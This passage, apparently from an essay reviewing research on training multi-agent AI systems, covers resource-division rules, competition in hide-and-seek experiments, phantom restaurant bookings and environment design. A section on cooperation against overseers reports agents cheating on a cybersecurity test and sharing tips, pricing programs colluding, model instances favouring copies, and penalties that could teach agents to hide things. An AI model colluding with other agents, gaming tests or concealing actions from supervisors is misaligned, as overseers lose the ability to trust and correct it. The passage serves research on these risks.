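| **Proportional rule** | 60% | 0% |
| **AI manager** | 65% | 36% |

The AI manager divided flowers more equally when the pool was large and was stricter when it was low. It usually excluded players who returned nothing for one to five rounds, then brought them back with a generous offer.

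The researchers wrote a simpler rule that does much the same. If R is the number of flowers in the pool, the rule divides a fraction (R/200)²² of them equally and the rest in proportion to what players returned. The fraction divided equally is 100% with 200 flowers, 32% with 190 and 10% with 180. In a second experiment, this rule did about as well as the AI manager in total and left less inequality. A retrained manager later beat it slightly on the total, but players preferred the simple rule, which they found fairer and easier to understand.

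Every condition had the same starting pool, growth rate and number of players, which is strong evidence that the rule alone determined how often shortages developed in this game. The result applies less well to an open orchard, because players in the game could never take more than the manager gave them. To have the same control over simulated agents, a designer would need a gate or a booking system.

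The players were also people from the UK and the US, and the researchers didn't test whether cooperative groups stayed cooperative under a worse rule. The results therefore support using good rules wherever agents work, but they don't show whether training under good rules gives agents a lasting disposition to cooperate.

Suggestions seem to be weaker than rules. In *From self-interest to collective action*, Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025) set a default amount for people to extract from a shared resource. A prosocial default reduced extraction only temporarily. Unlike the rules for dividing the pool, a default doesn't change the players' payoffs.

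### Whether agents need competition to become capable

Peaceful training might produce less capable agents. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, provide the best-known evidence that competition builds skill. They trained teams of one to three hiders and one to three seekers in a simulated space with walls, movable boxes and ramps. At each step after a preparation period, every hider earned 1 point if the whole team was out of sight and lost 1 if any hider was visible. The seekers received the opposite score. Neither team was directly rewarded for using the boxes or ramps.

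At first, the seekers chased and the hiders ran. After about 25 million episodes, the hiders were building shelters from boxes and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers learned to climb in using ramps, and 10 million episodes later the hiders started locking the ramps away at the edge of the area. By 380 million episodes, the seekers had learned to climb from a locked ramp onto a box and ride the box to the shelter. The hiders responded by locking every box first. Each team's success gave the other a new problem to solve, which a fixed task would not have done.

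The hide-and-seek experiment tells us more about competition between teams than about scarcity. The hiders and seekers had opposing goals, but they weren't competing for a limited supply of food, and more boxes wouldn't have ended the contest. Members of the same team shared a reward and learned to divide the work. In the last stage, teams of three hiders locked 36% more boxes than a single hider did.

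The skills also carried over only partly. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five other tasks in the same kind of world. On three, they did slightly better than agents that had trained from scratch or learned by seeking out unfamiliar situations. On the other two, they did no better than the better of those two groups.

Competition also taught the hiders to deny tools to their rivals. Part of their skill was locking ramps so that the other team couldn't use them. Other kinds of pressure can build skills without an opponent to defeat. Crowding, for example, taught the simulated clams to explore, though they had no means of attack. Peaceful training could still cause a large loss of capability in some areas. To measure that loss, researchers would have to train matched groups with and without competition and compare both their skills and their aggression.

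### Agents that have only known plenty

An agent trained with abundant resources may be harmless in that environment but helpless or unpredictable in others. In Neural MMO, agents trained in small populations starved when placed in crowded ones, and in Territory: Rooms, agents from peaceful groups earned very little reward when placed among aggressive ones. Developers who remove every shortage from training also lose the chance to see how the agent behaves when resources are scarce.

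Agents can learn to defend themselves without being rewarded for attacking first. Some training partners could be programs that attack on a fixed schedule, with payoffs set so that an agent loses by attacking a peaceful partner. In Prisoner's Dilemma terms, this removes greed but leaves fear, so an agent has a reason to respond to aggression but not to start it. An agent might still mistake a harmless partner for an aggressor, so the test should include partners whose behavior is ambiguous.

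### Scarcity after release

Developers can change the training environment, but deployed agents will still have to share limited computing power, customers and appointments. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which three competing AI reservation systems learn to make phantom bookings so that their own users always get a table. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and by the end of the evening hundreds of people have been unable to eat even though fully booked restaurants have empty tables.

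In this example, the booking agents change the environment after their release, and the restaurants adapt to them. Trivedi and colleagues argue that a fixed training world can't prepare agents for this, because the agents' success changes the conditions they trained for. They propose training and testing agents with partners that adapt, and treating institutions, such as reputation systems and bidding rules, as part of the design.

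Good rules can prevent conflict even when resources are scarce. For example, a restaurant that charged a deposit for each booking would make phantom bookings expensive without adding any tables. But someone has to be able to enforce the rule, and a company can do that far more easily for agents that share its own servers than for agents belonging to its competitors.

Competition between companies may also undo a developer's choices. If customers prefer an agent that always gets the table, companies that train more considerate agents will lose business. Forethought's *The importance of AI character* treats this as the main counterargument to designing AI systems' dispositions at all.

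Others hope that competition alone will favor cooperative agents, as evolution sometimes does. Trivedi and colleagues reply that for this to happen, agents must deal repeatedly with partners they can identify, and bad behavior must have time to fail before it does serious damage. AI agents often deal with one another anonymously, and developers can retrain or rename them. A platform could meet one of these conditions by giving each agent a lasting identity, which would support any cooperation the agents had learned.

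### Cooperation against overseers

Agents that cooperate well with each other could also cooperate against the people supervising them. Fortune reported in *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) that OpenAI's agents set up a message board and shared tips when they cheated on a cybersecurity test.

It isn't clear why the agents cooperated. Perrault and Wilder suggest that they may have valued the group's success for its own sake, that copies may have had the same goals, or that copies may have found it easy to guess where the others would look for messages. The first two explanations predict different behavior when copies' rewards conflict. An agent that values the group should still help a copy, whereas one that helps only because their goals match should stop.

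To separate such explanations, Perrault and Wilder simulated a platform where every instance of a model pays 10 credits per round to keep running. In one test, GPT-5.6 Sol could let its own instance shut down so that another received 10,000 extra credits. It often did so when the prompt described the other instance as its "continuation", but almost never when an otherwise identical description called it a "fork". Claude Fable 5.1 gave up its own instance for nearly any partner. Sol became more generous with credits when told that future partners would see its decisions, but Fable's behavior changed little. A designer who only rewards cooperation can't tell which of these tendencies the training has produced.

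Making agents compete wouldn't reliably prevent collusion either. *The Coming Crisis of Multi-Agent Misalignment* (2025) warns that competing agents may work together to obtain their rewards in ways that harm users. Trivedi and colleagues cite pricing programs that learned, without communicating, to keep prices above the competitive level because this increased each program's own profit.

Of these design choices, sharing rewards gives agents the most reason to cover for one another, because each agent's success then depends on the others'. Adding supply or capacity reduces conflict without rewarding agents for helping each other. A developer who uses shared rewards could include tasks in which helping a partner requires hiding something from a supervisor, and penalize agents that hide it. But the penalty only works when the supervisor finds out, so it could also teach agents to hide things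 better.

### Training in varied conditions

A compromise is to train agents in many different environments. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* recommends starting with simple cooperation and then varying the amount of competition, what each agent knows and whether agents can communicate. Variety helped in hide-and-seek, where agents went through fewer stages of strategy when Baker and colleagues randomized the environment less.

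Designers can automate part of this. In *From Trainee to Trainer* (2026), a language model redesigns its own training worlds after each round. In each puzzle, several agents must cross a map with holes without colliding. The model can change the mix of map sizes, the number of holes and the share of puzzles in which at least one agent must wait for another. Changing that share controls congestion almost directly.

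The order of the worlds matters too. Ngo has suggested starting agents in competitive worlds, where they might gain skills fastest, and moving them to safer ones as they improve. This plan depends on competitive habits fading after the move, even though the general argument for environment design assumes that peaceful habits last. Both could be true if, for instance, the most recent training has the most influence, but then a company that later trained the agent in competition would undo the benefit.

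Varying the supply alone could also teach agents to share when they see many apples and shoot when they see few. More variety would only make them better at telling the two situations apart. To avoid this, the designer has to vary the supply while ensuring that attacks never benefit the attacker. In the toy model with w = 0.3, attacking a peaceful rival never benefits the attacker at supplies between 0.7 and 1.2, although apples are scarce in the lower part of that range. Agents trained across this range would experience shortage without learning that shortage is a reason to attack.

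The designer should then test the agents in conditions left out of training, such as a supply of 0.4, unfamiliar partners or a new kind of resource. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* also proposes tests in which agents have reason to think that nobody is monitoring them. But the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions* warns that toy experiments with current language models can't provide robust evidence of how advanced agents will behave in real settings. It recommends measuring specific properties of agents and studying how each one affects their interactions. For example, the designer could measure whether an agent still attacks a rival when it gains nothing by removing it.
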